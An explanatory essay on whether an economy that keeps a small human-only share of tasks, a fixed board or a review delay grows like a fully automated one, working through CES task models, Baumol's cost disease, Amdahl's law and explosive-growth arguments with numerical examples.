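# Does an economy that still needs a small human input grow like a fully automated one?

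## Two economies and the task model that compares them

Economists who study long-run growth mostly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over tasks from people. Combine harvesters took over threshing, and industrial robots spot-welding. AI extends automation to thinking, including the research that produces better machines. How fast an economy would then grow may depend on whether machines do all of the work or nearly all of it.

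Two economies have the same computers, robots and AI systems. In the fully automated economy, machines can do every task in production and research, and it is profitable to use them for every task that growth depends on. In the nearly automated economy, machines do everything except a small set of tasks that only people do. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a possible example in which computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The human-only share, h, is the fraction of all tasks that only people can do or are allowed to do. If h is 5 percent, the nearly automated economy might grow about as fast as the fully automated one, or it might grow more like today's economy.

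The answer affects how fast an AI takeoff, the shift from ordinary growth to much faster growth, could be. US income per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the computer. If needing a small human input slows growth only a little, growth could take off while people still do some of the work, and a law that reserved certain decisions for people would do little to slow it. If that input limits the whole economy's growth, takeoff can't happen until the last tasks are automated, however good AI becomes at the others.

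Forecasters disagree on much the same point. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that experts' disagreement about those effects comes mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how quickly AI will progress. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks in production.

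### Output as a combination of tasks

Economists compare the two economies with a task model. Total output Y combines the amounts X₁, X₂ and so on of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a version in which the amount of a task equals the number of machines working on it times their productivity, plus the number of workers on it times theirs. Firms choose whichever is cheaper. They will still use a machine that works at a tenth of a person's speed if it costs less than a tenth of the wage.

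The tasks then combine through a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + … + aₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a on each task measures how important that task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and most of the argument about the two economies depends on it.

In a two-task example, machines do one task and people do the other, and each task has a weight of one half. Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. The machine task then grows while the human task stays at 1.

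| σ | Output when the machine task reaches 100 | Output when it reaches 10,000 | Output as it grows without limit | Machine task's share of spending at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit | 91% |

With σ below 1, the tasks are complements. A hundredfold increase in machine work can almost double output, but the next hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. Output has a ceiling that depends on σ and on the weight of the human task. At σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti choose, the ceiling would be only about 1.35 times initial output.

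When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of the two tasks. Output would still fall to zero if people stopped working, but a fixed amount of human work no longer caps it. When σ is above 1, machine work can replace human work. For example, if σ is 2 and the machine task is at 100, removing the human task entirely reduces output only from 30 to 25.

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the idea of modelling automation task by task to a 1961 model by David Champernowne. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, built it into a theory of growth in which inventions reduce the need for labour and raise the need for capital. In this theory, firms adopt a machine only where wages are high enough to make it worthwhile.

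In its simplest form, Zeira's model has σ equal to 1 and predicts that both the growth rate and capital's share of income will rise as automation proceeds. Neither rose for most of the twentieth century. To explain this, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed in 2018 that research also invents new tasks for people, perhaps as fast as it automates old ones. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, instead addressed the mismatch by setting σ below 1.

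That second repair has a drawback, because when every task is essential, a newly invented task can also hold production back, so adding it can lower output. Jones and Tonetti therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. For example, people once tilled soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. Nakamura and Zeira want their model to include new tasks that firms adopt, which requires σ above 1. So the choice of σ is partly a choice about what counts as a task, as well as a claim about how the economy works.

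### Weak links and the Baumol effect

A weak link is an essential task whose scarcity holds down total output however plentiful the others are. The standard example, from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), is the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, a product passes through a series of tasks, and each worker's skill is the fraction of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Expected output depends on all these fractions multiplied together. If nine workers out of ten are perfect and the tenth preserves half the value, the product is worth half of what it could be, and the other nine can't make up the loss because they can't do better than perfect.

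Kremer's model is about the quality of work, and the CES formula with σ below 1 applies similar logic to the quantity of work. Jones and Tonetti give the extreme case, in which each task has a weight of 1 and all but one are in infinite supply. Total output then equals the amount of the scarce task.

Weak links also change what people spend their money on. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow sectors take up more of it. This Baumol effect appears in the last column of the table. With σ at 0.5, the machine task starts with half of all spending. Once its output has grown a hundredfold, its price has fallen so far that its share is 1 percent.

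The shrinking share matters for growth because total output grows at the average of the tasks' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. In the example, the first doubling of machine work raises output by a third, while a later doubling, from 100 to 200, raises it by half a percent. As machines get better at the tasks they already do, each further improvement adds less to output, and the whole economy's growth rate approaches that of its slowest essential part.

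Computers seem to be an example of this. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of US private business income that goes to computers as an input rose only to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. We would expect this fall if σ is below 1. But it mostly reflects tasks that computers were already doing, and AI also lets machines do tasks they couldn't do before. Aghion and colleagues describe a race between cheaper machines, which lower capital's share of income, and newly automated tasks, which raise it. The computer figures show that the downward effect has been stronger over the past 25 years, but not whether it would remain so if automation sped up.

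### Machines that build machines

So far the supply of human work has stayed at 1 while machine work grew. The model treats them differently because an economy can use its rising output to build more machines, but it does not automatically get more people as it gets richer. As Trammell and Korinek (2023) write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, "capital accumulates with output whereas labor does not."

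The stock of machines, K, changes by sY − δK a year, where Y is output, s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. In today's economy, machines have diminishing returns. If the number of workers and the state of technology stayed the same, each additional machine would add less to output than the one before. Eventually all saving would go into replacing worn-out machines, and growth would stop. Growth has continued because technology has made workers more productive.

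Full automation removes the diminishing returns. When machines do every task, twice as many machines can do twice as much of every task, and output doubles. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines:

Y = BK

Here B is the output that one unit of machinery yields in a year. Dividing the change in the stock by the stock itself gives its growth rate, and as long as B stays constant, output grows at the same rate:

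growth = sB − δ

Full automation alone need not produce spectacular growth. Jones and Tonetti start their model economy with an investment rate of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and machines worth two and a half years of output. If an economy became fully automated with that ratio of output to machines, B would be 0.4 and growth would be 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent at the same investment rate would require a B of 1.75, more than four times as high.

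The two economies differ most when machines improve. In today's economy, a one-off improvement in technology raises the level of income, and growth then returns to its old rate. In the fully automated economy, a one-off rise in B permanently raises the growth rate, because better machines also build the next machines faster. If B keeps rising, growth keeps accelerating. Suppose B starts at 0.4 and improves by 5 percent a year, which directly adds 5 points to output growth. Output grows by 8 percent a year at the start, by 16 percent once B has doubled (about 14 years later), and by 32 percent once it has doubled again. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this acceleration with robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

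Land and other natural resources can limit growth because machines cannot build more of them. Trammell and Korinek consider a case where natural resources always earn 5 percent of income and technology improves at a steady rate. Instead of accelerating forever, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with about one and a half times when capital earns a third of income, roughly its share today. If natural resources were a weak link, with σ below 1, they would eventually stop growth altogether. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is near, because natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today and human energy use is less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface.

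The doubling argument fails in the nearly automated economy because twice as many machines can do twice as much of every task except the human ones. Jones and Tonetti show that if σ is below 1 and machines never become able to do those tasks, output eventually becomes proportional to human labour, and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at their remaining tasks.

### Research and the two senses of explosive growth

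Neither economy gets better machines for free. Research has to produce them, and most growth models describe it with an equation like the one in Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

A is the level of technology, R is the effort that goes into research, and c is a constant. A positive φ means that research has diminishing returns, so each further improvement of the same percentage takes more effort than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the ratio λ/φ in the US economy, taken from earlier work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, each time technology doubles, research effort has to become almost nine times as large to keep technology growing at the same pace. If the researchers are human, the size of the population soon limits such increases. If they are machines, the economy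 can pay for more of them out of its rising output, and their research improves technology and raises output again. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns if a 1 percent increase in machines raises output by more than 0.68 percent. Even with 5 percent of income going to land, the increase in output would be about 0.95 percent. But research also consists of tasks, and Aghion and colleagues apply the same CES formula to it, so a human task in research can be a weak link just as one in production can.

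When economists say that such a loop leads to "explosive growth", they can mean either of two things. One is that growth passes a threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when gross world product exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 percent in a year. They measure from the previous peak so that a quick recovery after a disaster doesn't count.

The other, mathematical meaning is that output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. This happens when growth speeds up enough as the economy gets larger. Suppose the growth rate is 2 percent now and doubles whenever output doubles. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the one after that a little over 6. These times add up to 50 years, so output becomes infinite in year 50. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the model must have stopped describing a real economy by then. Aghion and colleagues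 separate this case from a milder one in which the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date, as it does when output is BK and B grows at a steady rate.

An economy can be explosive in one sense and not in the other. With B fixed at 1.75 and the saving and depreciation rates above, output grows by 30 percent a year indefinitely but never becomes infinite. The economy whose output becomes infinite in year 50 is growing by only 4 percent a year in year 25.

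## What a fixed but small human input can mean

Suppose a country with very capable AI passes a law to keep people involved in the economy. The law could set up a national board of 100,000 people to oversee the machines. It could require an hour of human inspection for every $1,000 of output, or reserve certain jobs, such as nursing and judging, for people. It could impose a waiting period for human review before anyone builds a new kind of machine. Or it could reserve a long list of jobs and shorten it every year.

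All of these laws would keep a small human input, but their effects on growth would differ greatly. The economy could grow as fast as a fully automated one with the board, while the inspection rule would put a ceiling on output. The human-only share h describes only the reserved jobs. Most economic models cover only that case, so their results don't automatically apply to the others. The same differences arise if people stay involved because AI can't do something, rather than because a law requires it.

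### A fixed number of people

If the economy needs a total of 100,000 people, however much it produces, then once those people are at work it can produce more by adding machines, without adding people. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines, as under full automation, and grows at the same rate, sB − δ. Output would fall to zero without these people, but needing them doesn't slow growth. This is an inference from the growth equation rather than a published result.

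Some institutions use a roughly fixed human input. The US House of Representatives has kept 435 members while the economy has become many times larger, although the House's staff has grown. The human input can also stay fixed when everyone can share the results of the work. For example, people need to approve a machine's design only once, however many copies factories make.

Growth models usually exclude this case because they assume constant returns to scale, meaning that with a given technology, doubling all inputs doubles output. A fixed requirement breaks that assumption. If a country has 200,000 workers and puts 100,000 on the board, the other 100,000 are free for other work. If it doubles its workers and machines, 300,000 workers are free, three times as many as before, so output can more than double. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the economy by the research organisation Epoch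 AI, explicitly assumes constant returns when it combines tasks. The CES formula used by Aghion and colleagues and by Jones and Tonetti also has constant returns. With σ below 1, these models require human work to expand with the economy, so they can't show whether a fixed number of people would hold it back.

### A fixed amount of work per unit of output

The inspection rule does require human work to expand with the economy. A country with 100 million workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, has 200 billion hours of human work. If every $1,000 of output needs an hour of inspection, the country can't produce more than $200 trillion a year, even with unlimited machines. Once output reaches that limit, it can grow only if people work more hours in total or if each hour of inspection covers more output. If total hours stay the same and the inspection time needed per dollar of output falls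 by 3 percent a year, output can grow by about 3 percent a year. In the task model, this is the extreme case where σ is zero and machine work can't make up for missing human work at all.

Whether AI needs a fixed number of people or a fixed amount of work per unit of output depends on how much direction it needs as its jobs get bigger. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a person directing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. Each job consists of many small decisions, and the agent can guess what the person wants for most of them. But a fixed fraction are "novel", and the person has to specify those. The person also checks the work, corrects errors and divides the job into parts. Each of these activities takes time in proportion to the size of the job, so a job twice as big needs twice as much human effort.

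In this model, better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but doubling the number of decisions in a job still doubles the total effort. In one of Liang's simulations, a person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision on a job of 5,000 decisions. One unit is the effort needed to specify one novel decision. A better agent that catches most of its own mistakes reduces the effort per decision to 0.36 units.

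We can't learn from the simulations whether real agents behave this way, because proportionality is built into the model. Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping" and lists cases where it would fail. If an agent learned from the person's answers during the job, human effort might rise only with the logarithm of the job's size. Automatic tests or computer-checked proofs could remove most of the human checking. And if the agent could handle the whole job, the person would only need to start it, which would take the same amount of time whatever the job's size. For the economy as a whole, that would be like the board of 100,000.

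In an intermediate case, the human work needed could rise with the square root of output, so that an economy a hundred times as large would need ten times as many people. A constant workforce would still limit output, but each 1 percent increase in human hours would allow about 2 percent more output. Liang's model concerns single jobs, so applying it to a whole economy in this way is speculative.

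### A fixed share of tasks

If the law reserves certain jobs for people, or AI can't do them, the human input is a fixed share of tasks, h. Machine work can then partly make up for scarce human work. How much depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. The CES formula gives the exact output ceiling.

Start with an economy where people do everything. All tasks are equally important, their weights add up to 1, and people do one unit of each task, so output is 1. Machines then take over every task except a share h, and the amount of machine work becomes unlimited. With σ below 1, the exponent ρ in the formula is negative, so a very large amount of a task contributes almost nothing to the sum. At σ = 0.5, for example, ρ is −1, and a million units of a task contribute one millionth times the task's weight. The machine tasks therefore drop out of the sum, leaving only the human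 ones:

Y = (h × X^ρ)^(1/ρ) = h^(1/ρ) × X = h^(−σ/(1−σ)) × X

Here X is the amount of human work on each task that people still do. Its value depends on what happens to the workers whose tasks machines took over. If they stop working, X stays at 1:

ceiling without reallocation = h^(−σ/(1−σ))

If they all move to the remaining human tasks, the same workforce concentrates on a share h of the tasks. X rises to 1/h, and the ceiling is higher by that factor:

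ceiling with reallocation = h^(−1/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti use the first formula to describe an economy where people must always do 5 percent of tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves the second formula for AI research in which the number of researchers is fixed and AI models do the automated tasks. The same proof works for production if workers can do any of the human tasks equally well. The table shows the ceilings as multiples of what the economy produced when people did every task.

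| Human-only share, h | σ | Ceiling if freed workers move to human tasks | Ceiling if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 400 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.3 | 720 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 19,300 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

These ceilings assume that people don't get better at their own tasks. They range from a few times the original output to a million times, so calling an economy "capped" means little unless we know h, σ and what freed workers do. Small changes in σ matter too. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, taken from *GATE*. With h at 1 percent, the two ceilings would be about 134,000 and 1,340 times the original output.

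An economy needs a lot of machine work to get near the ceiling. In Tadepalli's model, output can't exceed the total amount of human and machine work, however many tasks machines can do. With h at 1 percent, σ at 0.3 and full reallocation, the same equations imply that machines would have to do about 390 times as much work as the original workforce for output to reach half the ceiling, and about 1,230 times as much for it to reach nine-tenths. Until then, more machines still raise output considerably.

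### Where the freed workers go

Reallocating workers to the tasks people keep multiplies the ceiling by 1/h, whatever the value of σ. If people keep 1 percent of tasks and everyone moves to them, a hundred times as many people work on each one, which directly relieves the shortage that limits the economy. A small share of tasks therefore need not mean a small amount of human work, since the whole workforce could be doing those tasks.

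Automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work in the remaining steps (Growiec 2021, *Automation, Partial and Full*), which gives workers a reason to move to them. But retraining takes time, and some people may never become good at the remaining tasks. *GATE* lets users choose between two extreme assumptions. By default, workers move freely to any task that machines can't yet do. Alternatively, each worker has the skills for only one task and can't move when a machine takes it over. Epoch AI describes free movement as a relatively aggressive assumption about AI's economic impact and no movement as an extremely conservative one.

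The truth is probably somewhere in between. The ceiling is proportional to the number of people who end up doing the human tasks, so if only a tenth of the workforce could do them, it would fall from 720 to 72. The formula also assumes that if people did a hundred times as much nursing, all of it would be worth having. That may be reasonable for care or teaching, where people might want far more attention than they get now. It seems less reasonable for judging, since a hundred times as many judges would soon run out of cases unless the number of disputes also grew.

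Reallocation also matters when automation is less extreme. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a third of GDP, or half of all labour income, and consider what would happen if machines did an unlimited amount of it. With σ at 0.3 and everything else unchanged, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. This calculation assumes that the freed workers add nothing elsewhere. If they moved to the other human tasks and were as good at them as the workers already there, they would double the amount of work done on those tasks, and the same formula would give a rise of about 48 percent.

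### Less room above today's economy

The ceilings in the table start from an economy where people do everything, which hasn't been true for centuries. Jones and Tonetti estimate that by 2023 machines did 81 percent of the tasks in the US private business sector. The figure is rough because they asked an AI research tool to list the tasks and judge which ones machines did. The estimate suggests that automation has already produced part of the possible gain.

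Jones and Tonetti don't calculate how much further automation could raise output, but their model and data allow an estimate. In 2023, workers received 58 percent of income and did the 19 percent of tasks that weren't automated. If their work was spread evenly over those tasks, each of the 19 percentage points received about 3 percent of all spending. Because the economy is already partly automated, we use that share of spending instead of h in the formula for the ceiling. With σ at 0.3 and no reallocation, unlimited automation of all but 1 percent of tasks would raise output to about 4.5 times its 2023 level.

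With reallocation, workers who now do 19 percent of tasks would move to the last 1 percent, putting 19 times as many people on each remaining task. The ceiling would then be about 85 times today's output, instead of 720 times. If people kept 5 percent of tasks, the ceiling would be only about 8.5 times with reallocation and 2.2 times without it.

An 85-fold increase would still be enormous. At its historical growth rate of 2 percent a year, US income per person would take more than two centuries to increase that much. But an 8.5-fold increase would take only about a century at that rate, so a faster-growing economy could reach the limit fairly soon.

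### A fixed delay

With the waiting period for new machines, human involvement costs time rather than labour. Computer scientists have a well-known formula for a similar problem. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits if part of a program has to run one step at a time. If a share h of the original running time can't be split up, and N processors divide the rest between them, the program becomes faster by this factor:

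speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/N)

As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/h. A job that takes 100 days, one of them spent waiting for a person's decision, can't take less than one day.

This is exactly the CES formula with σ at 0.5, no reallocation, and N units of machine work on each automated task. Amdahl's law therefore gives the same ceilings as the table in that case, 20 times for h = 5 percent and 100 times for h = 1 percent. The match comes from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that σ is 0.5 in the real economy. The limit is also 1/h if σ is zero and workers do move. For example, a carpenter who spends 1 percent of their working time on steps that machines can't do could make at most 100 times as many chairs if machines did the rest instantly.

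Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people who get a more powerful computer usually give it bigger problems. At Sandia National Laboratories, three scientific programs ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors, although 0.4 to 0.8 percent of their work was serial. For a fixed problem, Amdahl's formula would have limited the speedup to about 110 to 200 times. As HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015) explains, Gustafson's result depends on the serial part growing slowly or not at all as the problem gets bigger. The serial part is then like the board of 100,000, a human input that stays the same size however large the economy becomes.

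Human work that takes up 1 percent of the time in each round of research limits how often the economy can improve, whereas having to do 1 percent of tasks by hand limits how much it can produce. Suppose each round takes 100 days, including one day of human review, and raises output by half a percent. Output then grows about 1.8 percent a year. If machines did the other 99 days' work instantly, the economy could complete a round every day, and output would increase about sixfold in a year, provided that later improvements were no harder to find.

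A minimum delay would still rule out one of the two senses of explosive growth, in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. If every improvement in technology had to pass through a review of at least one day, only a finite number could happen before any given date. Output could nevertheless grow by far more than 30 percent a year. Both results are inferences from simple arithmetic, and they assume that the review takes no longer as projects get bigger.

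Real delays can be much longer than a day, and human thinking doesn't cause all of them. Liang treats physical delays as a separate limit. Even if an AI could design a perfect drug in seconds, clinical trials would still take years. A fully automated economy would face many of the same delays, so not all of them result from keeping people involved.

### A share that keeps shrinking

If the list of reserved jobs gets shorter every year, output has no fixed ceiling, even though people may always have something to do. With full reallocation and σ at 0.3, reducing h from 5 percent to 1 percent raises the ceiling tenfold, from 72 to 720. If h fell by 5 percent each year (from 5 percent to 4.75 percent in the first year), the ceiling would rise by about 7.6 percent a year with full reallocation and about 2.2 percent without it. Output could keep growing as long as there were enough machines to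 produce it.

Aghion and colleagues model an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the share of tasks done by people approaches zero but never reaches it. The economy settles into steady growth even without other technological progress, and workers still receive about two thirds of income. Automation in this model concentrates the same number of people on ever fewer tasks, which raises output as if each person were becoming more productive.

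Growth can also accelerate if automation speeds up. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, better AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, which leads to more research and even better AI. Although people always keep some tasks, AI technology can become infinitely advanced in finite time if the human share shrinks fast enough and AI also becomes efficient enough at the tasks it already does. In Jones and Tonetti's models of an economy whose human share approaches zero, growth exploded in some versions and stayed finite in others.

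## The case that any permanent human task sets the long-run growth rate

Output has no fixed ceiling if people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking. But some tasks may always require people, either because AI never learns to do them or because people decide not to let it. Several economists have argued that a nearly automated economy would then eventually grow only as fast as the supply and productivity of human work in those tasks, while a fully automated economy would have no such limit.

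### Baumol's two sectors

The argument goes back to William Baumol's attempt to explain why American cities kept running short of money. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily, such as manufacturing, and activities where it hardly rises, such as teaching and live music. Manufacturers can keep reducing the hours of work that go into an air conditioner because the buyer doesn't care how many it took. This is harder in teaching and music, where the labour is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and audiences would not want it played faster to save labour.

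Because workers can move between sectors, wages rise at about the same rate in both. In manufacturing, higher productivity pays for the higher wages. In teaching it doesn't, so lessons become ever more expensive compared with air conditioners. If people always spend the same fraction of their money on lessons, they buy fewer and fewer lessons per air conditioner. If they insist on the same number of lessons per air conditioner, more and more workers have to become teachers, and Baumol shows that growth then fades away:

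growth rate = r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

Here r is the growth rate of productivity in manufacturing, K is the initial ratio of teachers to factory workers, and t is the number of years elapsed. Suppose each sector starts with half the workers and factory productivity grows by 3 percent a year. The economy grows by 1.5 percent a year at first. After 50 years, 82 percent of workers are teachers and growth is down to about 0.5 percent. After a century, 95 percent are teachers and growth is 0.14 percent, although factory productivity is still growing by 3 percent a year.

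In the task model, a fixed ratio of lessons to air conditioners corresponds to σ = 0, and fixed spending shares correspond to σ = 1. Growth fades to zero at σ = 0, and does so more slowly for any σ between 0 and 1. At σ = 1, half of the workers stay in the factories and the economy keeps growing by 1.5 percent a year.

Baumol expected some activities that need people to absorb a growing share of the country's resources, as retailing and higher education were doing, and others to shrink. Hand-worked furniture was already a luxury trade, and large houses that needed many servants had almost disappeared. So an activity that needs people holds back the economy only if society keeps wanting it as it becomes more expensive.

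### Automation that stops, continues or finishes

Both of Baumol's sectors employ people, and neither automates its work. Aghion and colleagues combined the argument with automation. In their model, machines do a share β of all tasks and people do the rest, so h = 1 − β. If the economy spreads its machines (K) evenly over the automated tasks and its workers (L) evenly over the others, income divides as follows:

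capital's share / labour's share = (β/h)^(1/σ) × (L/K)^((1−σ)/σ)

With σ below 1, the two terms on the right are the two sides of the race between newly automated tasks and cheaper machines.

In one simulation, automation proceeds for 150 years at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share of income constant, while other technology improves by 2 percent a year. Growth equals 2 percent plus the growth rate of the machine stock multiplied by the share of tasks machines do. Growth accelerates throughout as that share rises. Automation stops in year 150. The equations imply that capital's share of income then falls towards zero and growth falls back towards 2 percent, whether machines do 60 percent of tasks by then or 99 percent. The final share of tasks automated affects how rich people become, but not how fast their income grows in the long run. Growth stays as high as 2 percent only because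 the other technology also makes people better at their tasks. If it improved only the machines, growth would fall to zero.

Growth can continue if automation never stops, for example if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. At σ = 0.5, automating about 1 percent of those tasks each year would be enough for 2 percent growth without any other technological progress.

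A footnote crediting Pascual Restrepo adds an important condition, that automation must not be too fast for the rate of saving. If the economy saves 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, the model's formulas at σ = 0.5 put capital's share of income at 35 percent when automation produces 2 percent growth and 50 percent when it produces 5 percent growth. At 15 percent growth, with machines taking over about 7.5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, capital gets all the income. If machines took over tasks any faster, the economy would be short of machines rather than people, and it would behave like a fully automated one even though people always kept some tasks. Whether h ever reaches zero therefore matters less for growth than whether it stops falling at some level above zero.

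Fully automating production makes growth accelerate if technology keeps improving, but output becomes infinite at a definite date only if research speeds up too. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines do all of the research, the feedback loop between research and output can make output infinite in finite time, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If machines also do all of the production, output can become infinite in finite time however quickly ideas become harder to find. Philip Trammell, who reviewed their paper for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, thought this could have been the headline result, but complained that it was "not even quite stated, let alone emphasized."

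A permanent human task in research breaks the loop if σ is below 1. With a fixed number of researchers, automating more of the other research tasks raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe a worse possible outcome, in which each innovation has a step that machines can do, followed by a step that needs people. As the machine step gets faster, new products replace old ones sooner, and inventors have less time to profit from them. In the extreme case, it no longer pays to employ people for the human step, and innovation tapers off. This result assumes that inventors depend on temporary profits, so a government that paid researchers directly might avoid it.

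Full automation doesn't guarantee a singularity either. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient they can become. If electricity is essential, slow progress in generating it could stop growth from accelerating. But a fully automated economy could build more power plants, and so keep growing.

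It would also have to save enough to build them. Seth Benzell, who also reviewed the chapter, objected to its assumption that the saving rate stays constant. In some models, workers save out of their wages and retired people spend their savings, so automation moves income from savers to spenders and can reduce investment enough to lower future output. Trammell and Korinek argue that as machines improve, the return on investing in them becomes so high that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent explosive growth, unless people become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

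### The last sub-task

Growiec shows the contrast most clearly with a model of one complex task made up of two sub-tasks. The sub-tasks are complements, but within a sub-task that machines can do, machines and people are substitutes. In the simplest version they are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

Suppose machines can do only one of the two sub-tasks. While machines are scarce, people work on both. As machines become more plentiful, people move to the sub-task that only humans can do, and labour's share of income falls. Once everyone has moved, extra machine work makes human work more valuable, because each person has more of the complementary sub-task to work with. Labour's share then rises towards 100 percent. Wages rise too, but only up to a limit, because output is limited. Growth then stops unless the number of people grows or they get better at their work.

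If machines can do both sub-tasks, the economy may at first look much the same. When machines are better suited to one sub-task, they do all of it for a period while people do all of the other, and labour's share rises. But once machine work is abundant enough, firms start using it for the second sub-task too. Labour's share then falls towards zero, and output grows as fast as machine work does.

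We therefore can't tell which economy we are in from a period in which machines make workers more valuable. Growiec cites his work with Jakub Mućk, which suggests that capital and labour have become less substitutable in the US since the 1980s. That fits both partial automation and the early stages of full automation.

One of Growiec's real-world examples pairs the camera company Kodak with the photo-sharing service Instagram. Automating parts of photography helped Kodak grow until it employed about 145,000 people. Instagram, which a team of 15 founded in 2010, lets people share pictures without any human work by the company. His other pair, the bookseller Borders and Amazon, fits less well. He describes Amazon as delivering a book without human input, but Amazon employs a great many people to pack and deliver goods.

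Automating more of a task can make the person who does the rest more valuable, but automating the last part makes that person less valuable because their work is no longer needed. Growiec calls this reversal a non-convexity. In a convex economy, returns to machines diminish steadily, so each extra machine adds no more to output than the one before. But when machines become able to do the last sub-task, extra machines that had become almost worthless are suddenly valuable again. This increase comes from the machines' new ability rather than their number. If they could do the whole task from the start, adding more of them would never increase the value of the next one.

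### Who earns the income

A small example shows how far incomes can diverge. As in the earlier two-task example, σ is 0.5, the sub-tasks have equal weights, and there is one unit of human work. Machines and people are equally good at any sub-task that both can do. Machine work rises from 1 unit to 10, and then to 100.

| Machine work | Output with one human-only sub-task | Labour's share | Total wages | Output with no human-only sub-task | Labour's share | Total wages |
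|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 1.65 | 5.5 | 9% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 50.5 | 1% | 0.50 |

The two economies start out identical. By the time machine work has grown a hundredfold, the fully automated economy produces about 25 times as much as the other, but its workers earn only about a quarter as much as workers in the other economy. Machine owners' income rises from 0.5 to 50 in the fully automated economy and falls from 0.5 to 0.02 in the other.

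Labour's share of income can shrink without wages falling. In the example, wages stay at 0.5 while labour's share falls to 1 percent. If machines and people were good at slightly different things, wages would rise, though more slowly than output. But wages can also fall. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which some capital is robots that work alone and some is equipment that people use. As robots improve, investors move money from equipment to robots, which can make workers less productive.

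In the economy with a human-only sub-task, labour's share gets close to 100 percent only if machine work becomes extremely cheap. At 100 units, the last unit of machine work earns about 2,550 times less than it did at the start, so nobody would invest in that many machines unless their cost had fallen enormously. Growiec avoids this problem by taking the amount of machine work as given. That assumption is reasonable for computing. He cites an estimate that the cost of a standard calculation has fallen by an average of 53 percent a year since 1940, and at that rate a 2,550-fold fall takes about ten years. The costs of robots and buildings have no comparable record of decline. If they fell more slowly, investment would stop earlier and the owners of robots and buildings would keep a larger share of income.

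The amount people work may also change. When Growiec lets people choose their hours, they work more as machines become plentiful if only humans can do one of the two sub-tasks, and less if machines can do both. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, people eventually stop working. He calls this technological unemployment, but the household in his model also receives the machines' income, so it chooses leisure partly because it is rich. People who owned no machines would not have that income, so their choice would be very different.

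### Scarce genius

A high share for labour as a whole could still leave most workers with little. Growiec assumes that everyone can do the remaining human work, but it may require rare abilities. Benzell and Erik Brynjolfsson's 2019 model of scarce "genius" is the closest published model to an economy that needs a small amount of human thinking. Benzell, Brynjolfsson and Saint-Jacques call the scarce input a "bottleneck" in a later version, *Digital Abundance Meets Bottlenecks* (2021).

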